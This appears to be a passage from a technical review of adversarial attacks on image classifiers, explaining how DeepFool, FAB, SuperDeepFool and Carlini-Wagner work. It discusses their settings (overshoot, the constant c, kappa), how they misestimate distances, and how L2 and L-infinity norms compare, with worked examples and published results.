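4. Step to the boundary with the smallest estimated distance. The step is the size of the gap times the gradient difference, divided by the squared norm of the gradient difference.
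5. If the network still gives the original label, start again from the new image.

Suppose the logits are 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for ship, and the gradient differences have norms of 4 for dog and 20 for ship. The estimated distances are 2/4 = 0.5 for dog and 5/20 = 0.25 for ship, so DeepFool steps toward ship, even though dog has the higher logit. The nearest class can change from one iteration to the next, and the final perturbation is the sum of all the steps.

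DeepFool treats the network's prediction as the original label, even if that prediction is wrong, so it may push a misclassified image into the correct class.

Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves every step unchanged, because the gaps and the gradient differences grow by the same factor. The large logits that defensive distillation produces therefore don't stall DeepFool the way they stall attacks on the softmax loss. This holds only if the algorithm works on logits. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, and Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025), in *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, both write it with class probabilities. Probabilities flatten out as the network becomes more confident, which makes the boundary look much farther away than it is. With two classes and a logit margin of 2, the first step on probabilities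 would be about 80% longer than the step on logits. With a margin of 10, it would be about a thousand times longer.

### Overshoot and the L-infinity version

The steps can approach the boundary without crossing it, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1 + overshoot, with an overshoot of 0.02. In the toy example, three steps from x = 3 add up to a perturbation of −1.992. Multiplying by 1.02 gives −2.032, which moves the input to 0.968, just across the boundary. Do and colleagues still used an overshoot of 0.02 ten years later.

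DeepFool can also minimise other norms. For L-infinity, it divides the logit gap by the L1 norm of the gradient difference (the sum of its absolute values) and moves every pixel by that amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient difference. In the two-pixel example, the L1 norm of the weights is 7, so each pixel moves by 2/7, or about 0.29, compared with a largest change of 0.32 in the L2 solution.

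With two classes, the first step of this version is an FGSM step with an epsilon that DeepFool calculates. Later steps use new gradients, whose signs can differ from those of the first, so some pixels may end up changed more than others.

### Why there is no strength setting

The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lists three settings for the library's DeepFool attack: the number of classes to test, a criterion for stopping when the steps become very small, and a maximum number of iterations. None of them directly sets the size of the perturbation, as epsilon does in FGSM.

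DeepFool stops as soon as the classifier mislabels the image, so raising the maximum number of iterations can help only with images on which the attack would otherwise fail. In two sets of L2 tests by Cinà and colleagues, the original DeepFool code had success rates of 91.9% and 95.5%. Mickisch and colleagues handled failures by adding random noise to the image and rerunning DeepFool until it succeeded. Lowering the limit can make the attack fail, since stopping early may leave the image with its original label.

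A larger overshoot moves the image farther along the same line, as a larger epsilon does in FGSM. Suppose the margin starts at 2 and falls at a steady rate along the perturbation, reaching zero at the boundary. An overshoot of 0.02 brings it to −0.04, which with two classes gives the wrong label a probability of 0.51. An overshoot of 0.5 brings it to −1 and the probability to 0.73. DeepFool selects the line to reach the boundary over a short distance, and that line is not guaranteed to lead deep into the wrong class.

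### Perturbations multiplied by 1, 2 and 3

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues enlarged DeepFool's perturbations in one experiment, to study training rather than attack strength. They trained existing MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for five more passes through the data, using only adversarial examples. They then measured robustness as the average ratio of the L2 norm of DeepFool's perturbation to the L2 norm of the image.

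Training on DeepFool examples increased this measure by about 50% for the MNIST networks and about 40% for one of the CIFAR-10 networks. Training on FGSM examples sometimes reduced it and also lowered accuracy on clean images. The same CIFAR-10 network had a test error of 21.2% after training on FGSM examples, 11.2% after training on DeepFool examples, and 11.5% after the same amount of extra training on clean images.

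They suspected that FGSM's perturbations were too large. But FGSM and DeepFool perturbations also differ in direction, so comparing the two couldn't isolate the effect of size. They instead kept DeepFool's directions and multiplied the perturbations by 1, 2 or 3 before training. Training on the magnified perturbations made the network less robust. They attribute this to perturbations large enough to change the digit itself. In their example, a handwritten 1 looks more like a 7 as the multiplier grows, but its training label is still 1.

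This is good evidence that perturbation size matters in this kind of training, but it comes from one network, and robustness was measured with the same attack that produced the training images. The training set contained no clean images. When Goodfellow and colleagues combined the loss on clean images with the loss on FGSM examples, their test error on MNIST fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. Mickisch and colleagues replaced half of each training batch with PGD examples, and their networks stayed farther from the decision boundary than ordinarily trained ones. Perturbations larger than the minimum can therefore still be useful for training.

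### Two tests of the minimum

The original paper describes DeepFool as a greedy algorithm that isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, but says that its results are probably close to that minimum. Eight years later, one of the paper's authors helped to show that DeepFool's perturbations often aren't close to the minimum.

The smallest perturbation that changes the label must end on the decision boundary, so that any shorter version of it leaves the label unchanged. It must also meet the boundary at a right angle, because otherwise another point on the boundary would be closer to the original image. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) checked both conditions in *SuperDeepFool*.

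For the first test, they scaled down DeepFool's perturbations for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and recorded how often the smaller perturbations still fooled a ResNet-18. The success rate fell sharply only when the scale was near 0.9. If the perturbations had ended on the boundary, it would have fallen sharply as soon as the scale dropped below 1. An overshoot of 0.02 can explain only a small part of that gap. The rest is consistent with the toy example that started from x = 0.5, where one step landed well past the boundary and the algorithm stopped.

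They also searched along each perturbation for the point where the label changes. This reduced DeepFool's distance from 0.19 to 0.16 on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and by 15 to 19% on three adversarially trained ones. The search needs only a few extra forward passes, so there is little reason to omit it when measuring distances with DeepFool.

For the second test, they measured the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient at the perturbed image. That gradient should be perpendicular to the boundary, and the ideal cosine is 1. DeepFool's cosine was 0.89 on LeNet, a small early network, but only 0.14 on ResNet-18 and 0.21 on WRN-28-10, a larger network. A cosine of 0.14 means an angle of about 82 degrees, so the perturbation ran almost parallel to the boundary.

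These angles probably exaggerate how much longer DeepFool's perturbations are than necessary. If the boundary were flat, a cosine of 0.14 would mean a perturbation seven times longer than necessary, but the measured excess is smaller. The angles also depend on the gradient at DeepFool's final image, which may lie some way past the boundary. Still, the difference in angle between LeNet and the two newer networks is large, which suggests that DeepFool's linear steps suit simple networks much better than complex ones.

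### Looking back at the original image

The angle is wrong because each DeepFool step takes the shortest route from the *current* image to the boundary, regardless of where the original image was. Suppose the original is at (0, 0) and the first step leads to (1, 0). The linear approximation there places the boundary along the horizontal line at height 1, so DeepFool goes straight up to (1, 1), and the total perturbation has a length of 1.41. The point (0, 1) is on the same line but only 1 away from the original.

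In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2020) introduce FAB, an attack that corrects this. FAB makes the same linear approximation as DeepFool but computes both the point on the approximate boundary nearest the current image and the point nearest the original. The next image is a weighted average of the two. The weight on the second point is at most 0.1, because the approximation is made at the current image and may be poor near the original. In the example, FAB would go to about (0.9, 1) instead of (1, 1), then extrapolate slightly for the same reason that DeepFool overshoots.

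FAB makes several other changes:

- DeepFool ignores the limits on pixel values while it computes a step and clips the image afterwards, which can leave it short of the boundary. FAB finds the nearest point that already respects the limits.
- When FAB finds an adversarial example, it moves the image 10% of the way back towards the original and continues, so later iterations can find smaller perturbations.
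- A short search at the end looks for the boundary on the line between the best adversarial example and the original.
- FAB can start again from random points near the original image.

Unlike DeepFool, FAB therefore has settings that can improve its search. Croce and Hein added the changes one at a time on an adversarially trained MNIST network, and together they brought the network's measured accuracy far below its accuracy under DeepFool. The table gives some of their results for the finished attack, as accuracy under attack (lower means a stronger attack).

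| Network | Norm and epsilon | DeepFool | FAB, 1 start | FAB, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | L2, 0.3 | 33.8% | 21.6% | 20.6% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L-infinity attacks | L-infinity, 8/255 | 32.9% | 23.8% | 23.3% |
| MNIST, ordinary | L2, 1.5 | 19.8% | 7.8% | 7.0% |
| MNIST, trained against L-infinity attacks | L-infinity, 0.35 | 89.8% | 48.7% | 23.8% |
| MNIST, trained against L-infinity attacks | L2, 2 | 91.6% | 15.6% | 0.2% |

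In the last row, DeepFool makes the network look almost immune to perturbations that can fool it on nearly every image. This network is an extreme case, and Croce and Hein think gradient masking is why other gradient attacks struggle with it. DeepFool's error was much smaller on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, where its mean L2 distance was 0.28 and FAB's was 0.21.

SuperDeepFool makes a simpler correction. It runs DeepFool until the label changes, computes the gradient there, and keeps only the part of the total perturbation that lies along that gradient. In the example, this takes the image from (1, 1) to (0, 1) in one move. If the network still assigns the original label to the new image, the cycle repeats from there. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also tried correcting after every DeepFool step, but that worked less well. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the median L2 distance was 0.15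 for DeepFool, 0.13 with a correction after every step, and 0.10 with a correction only after the label changed.

They compared all three attacks on larger networks. The figures are median L2 distances.

| Network | DeepFool | FAB | SuperDeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
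| ImageNet, adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 1.36 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| MNIST, network trained for robustness | 5.31 | 3.34 | 1.37 |

DeepFool's distances are 1.7 to 3.9 times SuperDeepFool's. The exact ratios are somewhat uncertain, because the 0.26 for WRN-28-10 doesn't match the 0.19 that the same paper gives for that architecture in its shortening test. SuperDeepFool's distances are also upper bounds on the minimum, so DeepFool's could exceed the true minimum by more than these ratios.

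The shortening test also helps separate the two faults. On the ordinary network, stopping at the boundary reduced DeepFool's distance from 0.19 to 0.16, while SuperDeepFool with the same search reached 0.09, so most of the excess came from the direction. On one adversarially trained network, the corresponding figures were 1.36, 1.13 and 1.04, so most of the excess came from running past the boundary.

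### When the error depends on the network

DeepFool overestimates distances by a factor that varies between networks, which can distort comparisons. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small patch. With the layers added, the median distance measured by DeepFool more than doubled, from 0.40 to 0.90, while the median measured by SuperDeepFool rose about 30%, from 0.16 to 0.21. Most of the increase DeepFool measured therefore came from a larger overestimate on the network with pooling.

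Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had made much the same criticism of FGSM in the original DeepFool paper. When they tracked the robustness of a CIFAR-10 network during training on FGSM examples, measurements with FGSM exaggerated the gain and missed an early drop that DeepFool detected.

The variation matters for studies that use DeepFool to measure the distance between images and the decision boundary. Mickisch and colleagues used it to track this distance as networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The average distance jumped after the first pass through the data and then declined, even late in training when the networks' accuracy had nearly stopped changing. The researchers treated DeepFool's distances as upper bounds and said the accuracy of these bounds still needed checking with other attacks or formal proofs. The decline may well be real, but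 the bounds alone can't establish it, because DeepFool's error could also have changed during training.

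## Carlini-Wagner: choosing the trade-off constant and the confidence

DeepFool estimates distances with linear approximations, which fit some networks poorly. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses gradient descent instead, so it can follow a curved boundary and keep shrinking the perturbation after the label has changed. It also has two settings that DeepFool lacks, which several recent papers confuse. The trade-off constant c determines whether the search reaches the wrong class at all, and the confidence parameter kappa determines how far past the boundary it goes.

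### Turning the constraint into a penalty

Carlini and Wagner start from the minimum-norm problem for a chosen target class. Gradient descent can't solve this directly, because a label changes all at once and gives no hint of which way to move beforehand. They therefore replace the requirement with a loss, f, and add it to the squared distance:

minimise (L2 norm of the perturbation)² + c × f(perturbed image)

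f = max(largest other logit − target's logit, −kappa)

With kappa at 0, f is the highest logit minus the target class's logit, so it is zero once no other class has a higher logit than the target. If the target is ship and the logits are 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for ship, f is 5. If a few steps change the logits to 4, 3 and 2, f falls to 2.

For an untargeted attack, the loss becomes max(margin, −kappa), since any wrong class may score highest. In their evaluation, Carlini and Wagner instead ran the targeted attack on every wrong class (on ImageNet, a random sample of 100) and, for the easiest case, kept the result closest to the original input.

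The perturbed pixel values also have to stay between 0 and 1. Clipping them after every step is the obvious remedy, but it interferes with optimisers that carry momentum over from earlier steps. Putting the clipping inside the loss creates a different problem: once a pixel value has drifted well above 1, small changes to it have no effect, so its gradient is zero and it stays stuck. Carlini and Wagner instead let the optimiser adjust an unrestricted number w for each pixel value:

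pixel value = (tanh(w) + 1) / 2

Because tanh(w) always lies between −1 and 1, the pixel value (tanh(w) + 1)/2 is valid for every w. A w of 0 gives 0.5, and a w of 2 gives 0.98. Carlini and Wagner could therefore use Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size to each variable. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good solutions, but Adam reached them much sooner.

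Gradient descent can settle in a poor local minimum, so the attack can also start from several random points around the original image. It draws them from a ball whose radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far.

Rounding pixel values to the whole numbers stored in an image file can undo a Carlini-Wagner attack because the changes are so small. On CIFAR-10, the mean perturbation for a random target has an L2 norm of 0.33, or about 1.5/255 per pixel value if spread evenly over all 3,072. When rounding undid the attack, Carlini and Wagner changed one pixel value at a time to a neighbouring level until the attack worked again, and this never failed. FGSM rarely has this problem at an epsilon such as 0.1, where each change is about 25 levels.

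### Seven candidate losses

The logit difference was one of seven losses that Carlini and Wagner tried. They ran each on 1,000 MNIST instances, searching for the best c every time. These are the results with the tanh variable, with mean distances calculated over successful attacks only.

| Loss | Success, random target | Mean distance, random target | Success, hardest target | Mean distance, hardest target |
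|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cross-entropy for the target class | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 7.76 |
| 2. Largest other probability minus the target's, floored at 0 | 44% | 3.22 | 18% | 2.93 |
| 3. Smooth version of loss 2 | 44% | 3.47 | 17% | 3.09 |
| 4. 0.5 minus the target's probability, floored at 0 | 55% | 4.03 | 24% | 3.55 |
| 5. Minus the logarithm of the target's probability, rescaled | 100% | 3.58 | 100% | 6.42 |
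| 6. Largest other logit minus the target's, floored at 0 | 100% | 3.47 | 100% | 6.03 |
| 7. Smooth version of loss 6 | 100% | 3.53 | 100% | 6.20 |

The small distances for losses 2 to 4 are misleading because those attacks succeeded only on the easier images. Among the losses that always succeeded, the logit difference (loss 6) gave the smallest perturbations and cross-entropy the largest. The tanh variable contributed little to this result. With loss 6 and a random target, clipping after each step gave a mean distance of 3.41, slightly smaller than with the tanh variable, and clipping inside the loss gave 4.11.

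(All these distances are larger than the 1.76 that the same paper reports for the finished attack on random MNIST targets. The table may contain squared distances, which are what the attack minimises, so only comparisons within it are safe.)

Carlini and Wagner explain the ranking by the balance between the two terms. A single value of c has to work from the first step to the last, so the gradient of f should stay about the same size throughout. They checked this on straight lines from original images to adversarial examples and found that the target's logit changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The target's probability therefore stays nearly flat at first and then rises sharply. They report an average gradient of about one millionth near the original image and one half at the closest adversarial example. The attack needs a c of around a million to start moving, but that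 value is far too large once the gradient has grown. The average c for loss 4 was indeed about a million.

This explanation works well for losses 2 to 4, which use probabilities directly. It works less well for cross-entropy, even though Carlini and Wagner apply it there too. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the target's probability, and the logarithm cancels the flatness. Its derivatives are

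with respect to the target's logit: −(1 − target's probability)

with respect to any other logit: that class's probability

At the original image, the target's probability is near 0 and the current class's is near 1, so the gradient is nearly the same as that of the logit difference. The gradient fades at the end of the search, when the target's probability approaches 1. Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020) prove a version of this result in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*.

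The results for loss 5 add to the doubt. Its published formula takes the logarithm of a number that can't be positive, so it must contain a misprint. The most likely correction, −log(2 × target's probability), equals cross-entropy plus a constant, and a constant doesn't affect gradient descent. Yet loss 5 did almost as well as the logit difference, while cross-entropy did clearly worse. If that correction is right, the implementations of loss 5 and cross-entropy must have differed in some way that the formulas don't show.

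Ozbulak and colleagues also compared the losses on ImageNet, using a ResNet-50 and 1,000 adversarial examples per loss. They made every step add the same amount of perturbation with every loss. Cross-entropy then changed the label with the least total L2 perturbation, and in fewer steps than the Carlini-Wagner loss. Their comparison left out the distance penalty and the search over c, so it doesn't overturn the MNIST ranking, but it suggests that cross-entropy is a reasonable loss when the goal is only to reach the boundary.

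The logit difference has a clearer advantage over cross-entropy beyond the decision boundary. Once the network gives the target class a probability near 1, the cross-entropy gradient is almost zero, and taking its sign, as FGSM does, doesn't help if it rounds to exactly zero. Logits aren't bounded the way probabilities are, so an attack that uses them can keep increasing the target's lead.

### What c does

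A simplified case shows how c works. Suppose the target class trails by G logits, and the gap closes by s logits for every unit of distance. For a perturbation of length d, with kappa at 0, the attack minimises

d² + c × max(G − s × d, 0)

While the target is still behind, lengthening the perturbation raises the first term at a rate of 2d and lowers the second at a rate of c × s. The two rates balance at d = c × s / 2. If that point comes before the boundary, which lies at d = G / s, the search stops there and the attack fails. It reaches the boundary only if

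c ≥ 2G / s²

If the target class's logit is 4 below the highest logit and the gap shrinks by 5 per unit of distance, the boundary is at a distance of 0.8, and c must be at least 0.32 for the search to reach it. With c = 0.1, the search stops at a distance of 0.25, where the gap is still 2.75 logits.

In this example, every c above 0.32 has the same solution, exactly on the boundary, because f stops falling there. A large c does harm in practice because gradient descent has to find that solution on a curved surface. Carlini and Wagner describe the early steps as too greedy. These steps follow the direction in which f falls fastest and practically ignore the distance term, so the search can end up at a more distant part of the boundary.

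Carlini and Wagner ran their attack on MNIST with values of the trade-off constant c from 0.01 to 100. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. It always succeeded when c was above 1, but the adversarial examples were farther from the originals.

The formula also shows why those numbers don't carry over to other networks. If training makes a network more robust by halving the slope to 2.5, the boundary moves out to 1.6 and the minimum c rises fourfold, to 1.28. Rescaling the logits changes the minimum c without moving the boundary. If we divide all the logits in the first example by 10, the gap becomes 0.4 and the slope 0.5, so the boundary stays at 0.8 but the minimum c rises to 3.2.

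### Searching for the smallest c that works

Carlini and Wagner choose the trade-off constant c separately for each attack, using a modified binary search for the smallest value that succeeds. Suppose the minimum is 0.32, and the attack has failed at 0.1 and succeeded at 1. The search tries the midpoint, 0.55, which works, then 0.325, which also works, then 0.2125, which fails, and continues until the interval is narrow enough. Each round is a complete run of gradient descent, which is a large part of why the attack is slow.

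The smallest successful c is usually nearly as good as the best one. Its perturbation was within 5% of the best c's in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. These percentages compare values of c within the same attack, so they don't measure how close the perturbation is to the true minimum.

Some software leaves the choice of c to the user. TorchAttacks, a public attack library, takes a single value, and its results in the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues look like those of an attack with a fixed c. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, its version of the attack succeeded on every image, but with needlessly large perturbations. The benchmark's optimality measure compares an attack's robustness curve with the best curve from all the attacks combined. TorchAttacks scored 65% on this measure, while the versions in CleverHans, Foolbox and a third library scored about 96%. On an adversarially trained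 network, the TorchAttacks version succeeded on only 73% of images, compared with at least 99% for the other three.

A c that is too large for the first network and too small for the second would produce this pattern, but Cinà and colleagues didn't trace the cause. Another library's version succeeded on only 61% of images on the adversarially trained network, so other faults can lead to similar failures.

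### The L-infinity version

Changing the norm is not enough to make the L2 attack work in L-infinity. The L-infinity norm depends only on the largest change, so its gradient acts on one pixel value at a time. If two pixel values have changed by 0.50 and 0.49, one step reduces the first change while the second grows past it, the next step does the reverse, and the search goes back and forth.

Carlini and Wagner replace the norm with a penalty on every change that exceeds a threshold, tau:

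minimise c × f(perturbed image) + sum over all pixel values of max(change − tau, 0)

Tau starts at 1. If a run ends with every change below tau, the attack multiplies tau by 0.9 and runs again from the solution it just found. Otherwise it stops. The attack starts c at a very small value and doubles it until it finds an adversarial example. Because tau falls in steps of 10%, the final perturbation can be about a tenth larger than necessary even when every run works perfectly.

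In the original tests, this version found perturbations about as small as those from repeated small FGSM steps, and it never failed. It did worse in later tests by Cinà and colleagues, who list it among the five worst L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10. Its average optimality was 62.5%, about the same as FGSM's 62.9% when FGSM searches for its smallest working epsilon. Each attack was limited to 2,000 queries per image, which may have hurt this one because it has to solve a new problem for every value of tau.

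### What kappa means

With kappa at 0, the loss stops falling when the target class draws level with its nearest rival. A positive kappa lets the loss go on falling until the target leads every other class by kappa logits. Because the softmax exponentiates the logits, a lead in logits is a ratio of probabilities:

target's probability / another class's probability = exp(target's logit − that class's logit)

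A lead of kappa logits therefore makes the target class at least e^kappa times as probable as any other class. The last column of this table gives the target class's lowest possible probability with that lead in a ten-class problem, which occurs when the other nine classes are tied.

| Kappa | Target's probability relative to any other class | Lowest possible probability, ten classes |
|---|---|---|
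| 0 | 1 to 1 (a tie) | 10% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 94% |
| 10 | 22,026 to 1 | 99.96% |
| 20 | 485 million to 1 | 99.999998% |

Raising kappa from 10 to 20 hardly changes the probability, but it still demands ten more logits, and the perturbation has to grow to supply them. In the simplified case, the distance becomes (G + kappa) / s. With a gap of 4 and a slope of 5, it rises from 0.8 at a kappa of 0 to 1.8 at a kappa of 5 and 4.8 at a kappa of 20. (A real network's logits won't keep changing at a constant rate over such distances.)

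The minimum c also rises, from 0.32 to 0.72 at a kappa of 5. The search over c should therefore count a run as successful only when the target's lead has reached kappa. If it accepts any image classified as the target, it will go back down to 0.32 and return an image that is barely misclassified, whatever kappa the user set.

Small values of kappa may have no effect. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) describes an attack on a network that detects and locates inserts in CT scans. The attack's success rate stayed nearly constant until kappa reached about 0.5. The paper's explanation is that the optimiser's solutions already had a lead of more than that, so requiring a smaller lead excluded none of them. Gradient descent takes finite steps, so it tends to land a little past the boundary even when kappa is 0.

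### The same kappa on different networks

The ratio of e^kappa holds for every network with a softmax, but reaching it is much harder on some networks than on others. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 100 changes no labels but makes every lead 100 times larger, so a perturbation that used to produce a lead of 0.2 now produces a lead of 20.

Defensive distillation produces differences about this large. In Carlini and Wagner's experiments, it raised the average sum of the absolute values of an image's logits from 5.8 to 482. One class's lead over another can't exceed that sum, so to reach a kappa of 20 on the ordinary network, the attack must produce an image whose sum is at least 20, more than three times the average. On the distilled network, 20 is only about 4% of the average. Going by the ratio of the two averages, a kappa of 20 on the ordinary network corresponds to about 1,660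 on the distilled network.

Comparing two networks at the same kappa can mislead. If the attack needs smaller perturbations on one of them, that network may be less robust, or it may just have larger logits. Expressing kappa as a multiple of each network's typical margin on clean images would remove most of the effect of logit scale. The problem doesn't arise at a kappa of 0, because two equal logits stay equal when both are rescaled.

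For that reason, and because any positive kappa lengthens the perturbation, a kappa of 0 is the right value for measuring the smallest perturbation that changes a label. Carlini and Wagner used 0 for all their distance measurements.

### Raising kappa for transfer

A higher kappa helps when the adversarial example has to fool a network other than the one it was made for. The second network's boundary will lie in a slightly different place, so an image that has barely crossed the first boundary may not have crossed the second.

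To test this, Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks, each on half of the training data. They made adversarial examples on the first with kappa values from 0 to 40 and tried them on the second. The share that transferred rose roughly linearly up to a kappa of about 20 and then stayed near 100%. When they trained the second network with defensive distillation, the transfer rate reached 100% only at a kappa of 40.

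The distilled network's large logits don't explain this difference, since kappa applied to the first network's logits in both cases. The result means that distillation made transfer harder, but also that an attacker could defeat the distilled network without using its gradients, by attacking an ordinary network with a higher kappa. Carlini and Wagner recommend testing any new defence the same way, by making high-confidence adversarial examples on an undefended network and checking whether they transfer to the defended one.

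The experiment doesn't separate the effect of confidence from that of perturbation size. Raising kappa also makes the perturbation larger, and larger perturbations can transfer better for that reason alone, as FGSM's do when epsilon rises. The transfer rates appear without the matching distances, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from size alone. MNIST also tolerates larger perturbations than most image collections, and the two networks had the same architecture. Kappa values of 20 and 40 are therefore poor defaults for other networks. Anyone who needs transfer should try a range of values on the source network and report the L2 norm at each.

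Ozbulak and colleagues nevertheless used the original paper's kappa of 20 for their ImageNet experiments. Kappa also matters when testing detectors of adversarial inputs, because it changes the images the detector scores.

### Settings in papers from 2025 and 2026

*DASH* (Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues, 2025), *RDI* (2025), *Ignition Phase* (2025) and *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) fix c in advance instead of searching for it. Three of them set kappa to 0, but the value of c and the name for it vary across the four papers.

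| Paper | Value of c | Name for c |
|---|---|---|
| Nafi and colleagues | 10 | Confidence parameter |
| *RDI* | 1 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 0.5 for CIFAR-10, 0.1 for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet | Confidence parameter |
| *Ignition Phase* | 1 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 2 for MNIST | Confidence |
| *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* | 1 | Box constraint parameter |

Three of the four use a name that belongs to kappa. A reader who sees a "confidence" of 10 could easily take it for a lead of 10 logits, a probability ratio of 22,026 to 1, when the attack aimed for a tie. The fourth name is also wrong, since the box constraint requires pixel values to stay between 0 and 1, and the tanh variable enforces that. *Ignition Phase* also wrongly describes kappa as a parameter for targeted attacks, since the untargeted loss has the same parameter and uses it to set a margin of −kappa.

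Two of these papers also treat c as a measure of strength, like epsilon. *Ignition Phase* doubles c on MNIST as part of making its attacks more intense. *RDI* reduces c from 1 to 0.5 to 0.1 across its datasets, and epsilon for its fixed-budget attacks from 0.3 to 0.1 to 0.01. Unlike epsilon, c doesn't limit the size of the perturbation. Raising c can make a failed attack succeed, but after that it tends only to make the result worse.

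A fixed c causes a more serious problem when a paper reports the result as a success rate or as accuracy under attack. In the simplified case, an attack with a c of 1 succeeds whenever 2G / s² is at most 1, while the distance to the boundary is G / s, so the success rate doesn't measure distance. The attack succeeds on the network with a gap of 4 and a slope of 5, where it needs a c of only 0.32. Dividing that network's logits by 10 raises the required c to 3.2, so the attack fails, although every adversarial example is in the same place. A defence that merely shrinks the logits could therefore look robust in such a test. This matters less for Nafi and colleagues, who use Carlini-Wagner as one of ten ingredients in a combined attack and not as a measure of distance.

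Other papers use the name "Carlini-Wagner" for a fixed-budget attack. *MemLoss* (2025) reports a test that runs PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss within an L-infinity epsilon of 8/255. This keeps the logit difference but drops the distance term, so the trade-off constant c is no longer needed. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) lists a "CW-20" attack with an epsilon of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255, the same settings as its PGD attack, so it is apparently also PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss. Such an attack is a valid test of accuracy at one epsilon. Its results can be compared with those of FGSM and PGD, but they can't replace the distances that the original Carlini-Wagner attack measures.

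## The three attacks measured in the same units

Papers usually measure FGSM's perturbations in L-infinity and those of DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner in L2, so readers can't compare the figures directly. On a linear classifier, we can work out all three attacks exactly, which shows how much of the difference between the figures comes from the norm alone.

### Four pixels by hand

In this example, a linear classifier with two classes labels an image of four pixels. The margin starts at 3 and rises by 5, 1, 1 or 3 for each unit added to the first, second, third or fourth pixel. These weights have an L1 norm of 5 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 10 and an L2 norm of √(25 + 1 + 1 + 9) = 6. For simplicity, pixel values have no limits, so the attacks never need clipping.

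FGSM lowers every pixel by epsilon, which lowers the margin by 10 × epsilon. The margin reaches zero at an epsilon of 0.3. Changing four pixels by 0.3 each gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of √(4 × 0.09) = 0.6.

DeepFool goes straight to the nearest point on the boundary, which is 3/6 = 0.5 away. It changes the pixels by −0.417, −0.083, −0.083 and −0.25, in proportion to their weights. The overshoot then lengthens the perturbation to 0.51.

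The L2 version of Carlini-Wagner looks for the same nearest point, so with a kappa of 0 it also ends at 0.5 if its search converges. With a kappa of 3, the wrong class has to lead by 3 logits. The margin must then fall by 6 instead of 3, which takes a distance of 1.0. In general,

distance = (3 + kappa) / 6

so every extra logit of confidence adds another sixth.

| Attack | L2 norm | L-infinity norm | Final margin |
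|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, smallest epsilon that works | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0 |
| DeepFool, overshoot 0.02 | 0.510 | 0.425 | −0.06 |
| Carlini-Wagner, kappa 0 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0 |
| Carlini-Wagner, kappa 3 | 1.000 | 0.833 | −3 |

FGSM has the smallest perturbation in L-infinity and Carlini-Wagner at a kappa of 0 has the smallest in L2, the norms they were respectively built for, although neither attack made any error. DeepFool's L-infinity version would tie with FGSM, since it moves every pixel by 3/10 = 0.3.

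Shrinking a perturbation to fit the other norm's limit doesn't work either. If we cut DeepFool's largest change from 0.417 to 0.3, the margin falls only to 0.58 and the label stays the same. If we shrink FGSM's perturbation to an L2 norm of 0.5, epsilon is 0.25 and the margin falls only to 0.5, so the label again stays the same.

For any linear classifier with two classes, FGSM's L2 norm exceeds the smallest possible one by a factor of

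√n × (L2 norm of the weights) / (L1 norm of the weights)

where n is the number of pixel values. Here the factor is 2 × 6/10 = 1.2. It is 1 if all the weights are equally large and √n if only one of them isn't zero. For a large number of weights that follow a bell curve around zero, it is about 1.25. So if FGSM needs five or ten times as much L2 as another attack on a real network, the choice of norm is probably not the whole reason, unless a few pixels dominate the gradient.

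### Converting between norms

For a perturbation of n pixel values, *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) gives the standard inequality:

L-infinity norm ≤ L2 norm ≤ √n × L-infinity norm

For a given L∞ size, a perturbation's L2 size is smallest when only one pixel value changes and largest when they all change by the same amount. Apart from clipping, FGSM changes every pixel value by epsilon, so its L2 size is epsilon times √n, where n is the number of pixel values.

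| Images | Pixel values | √n | L2 norm at an epsilon of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 28 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55 | 0.22 |
| ImageNet at 224 by 224 | 150,528 | 388 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet at 299 by 299 | 268,203 | 518 | 2.0 |

*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) uses the same rule to match its two kinds of attack. It converts an L-infinity epsilon of 3/255 on 224 by 224 images to an L2 norm of about 5 (4.6 before rounding), and calls this the worst case.

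Clipping makes the true figure smaller, mostly on MNIST. Korotkova and Katrutsa counted how many pixel values FGSM changed. It changed practically all of them on CIFAR-10, but an average of only 476 of 784 on MNIST, probably because FGSM can't darken a pixel that is already black. With 476 changes, the factor is about 22 instead of 28.

Converting an L2 norm to an L-infinity norm is much less certain, because a CIFAR-10 perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.17 might change every value by 0.003 or a single value by 0.17.

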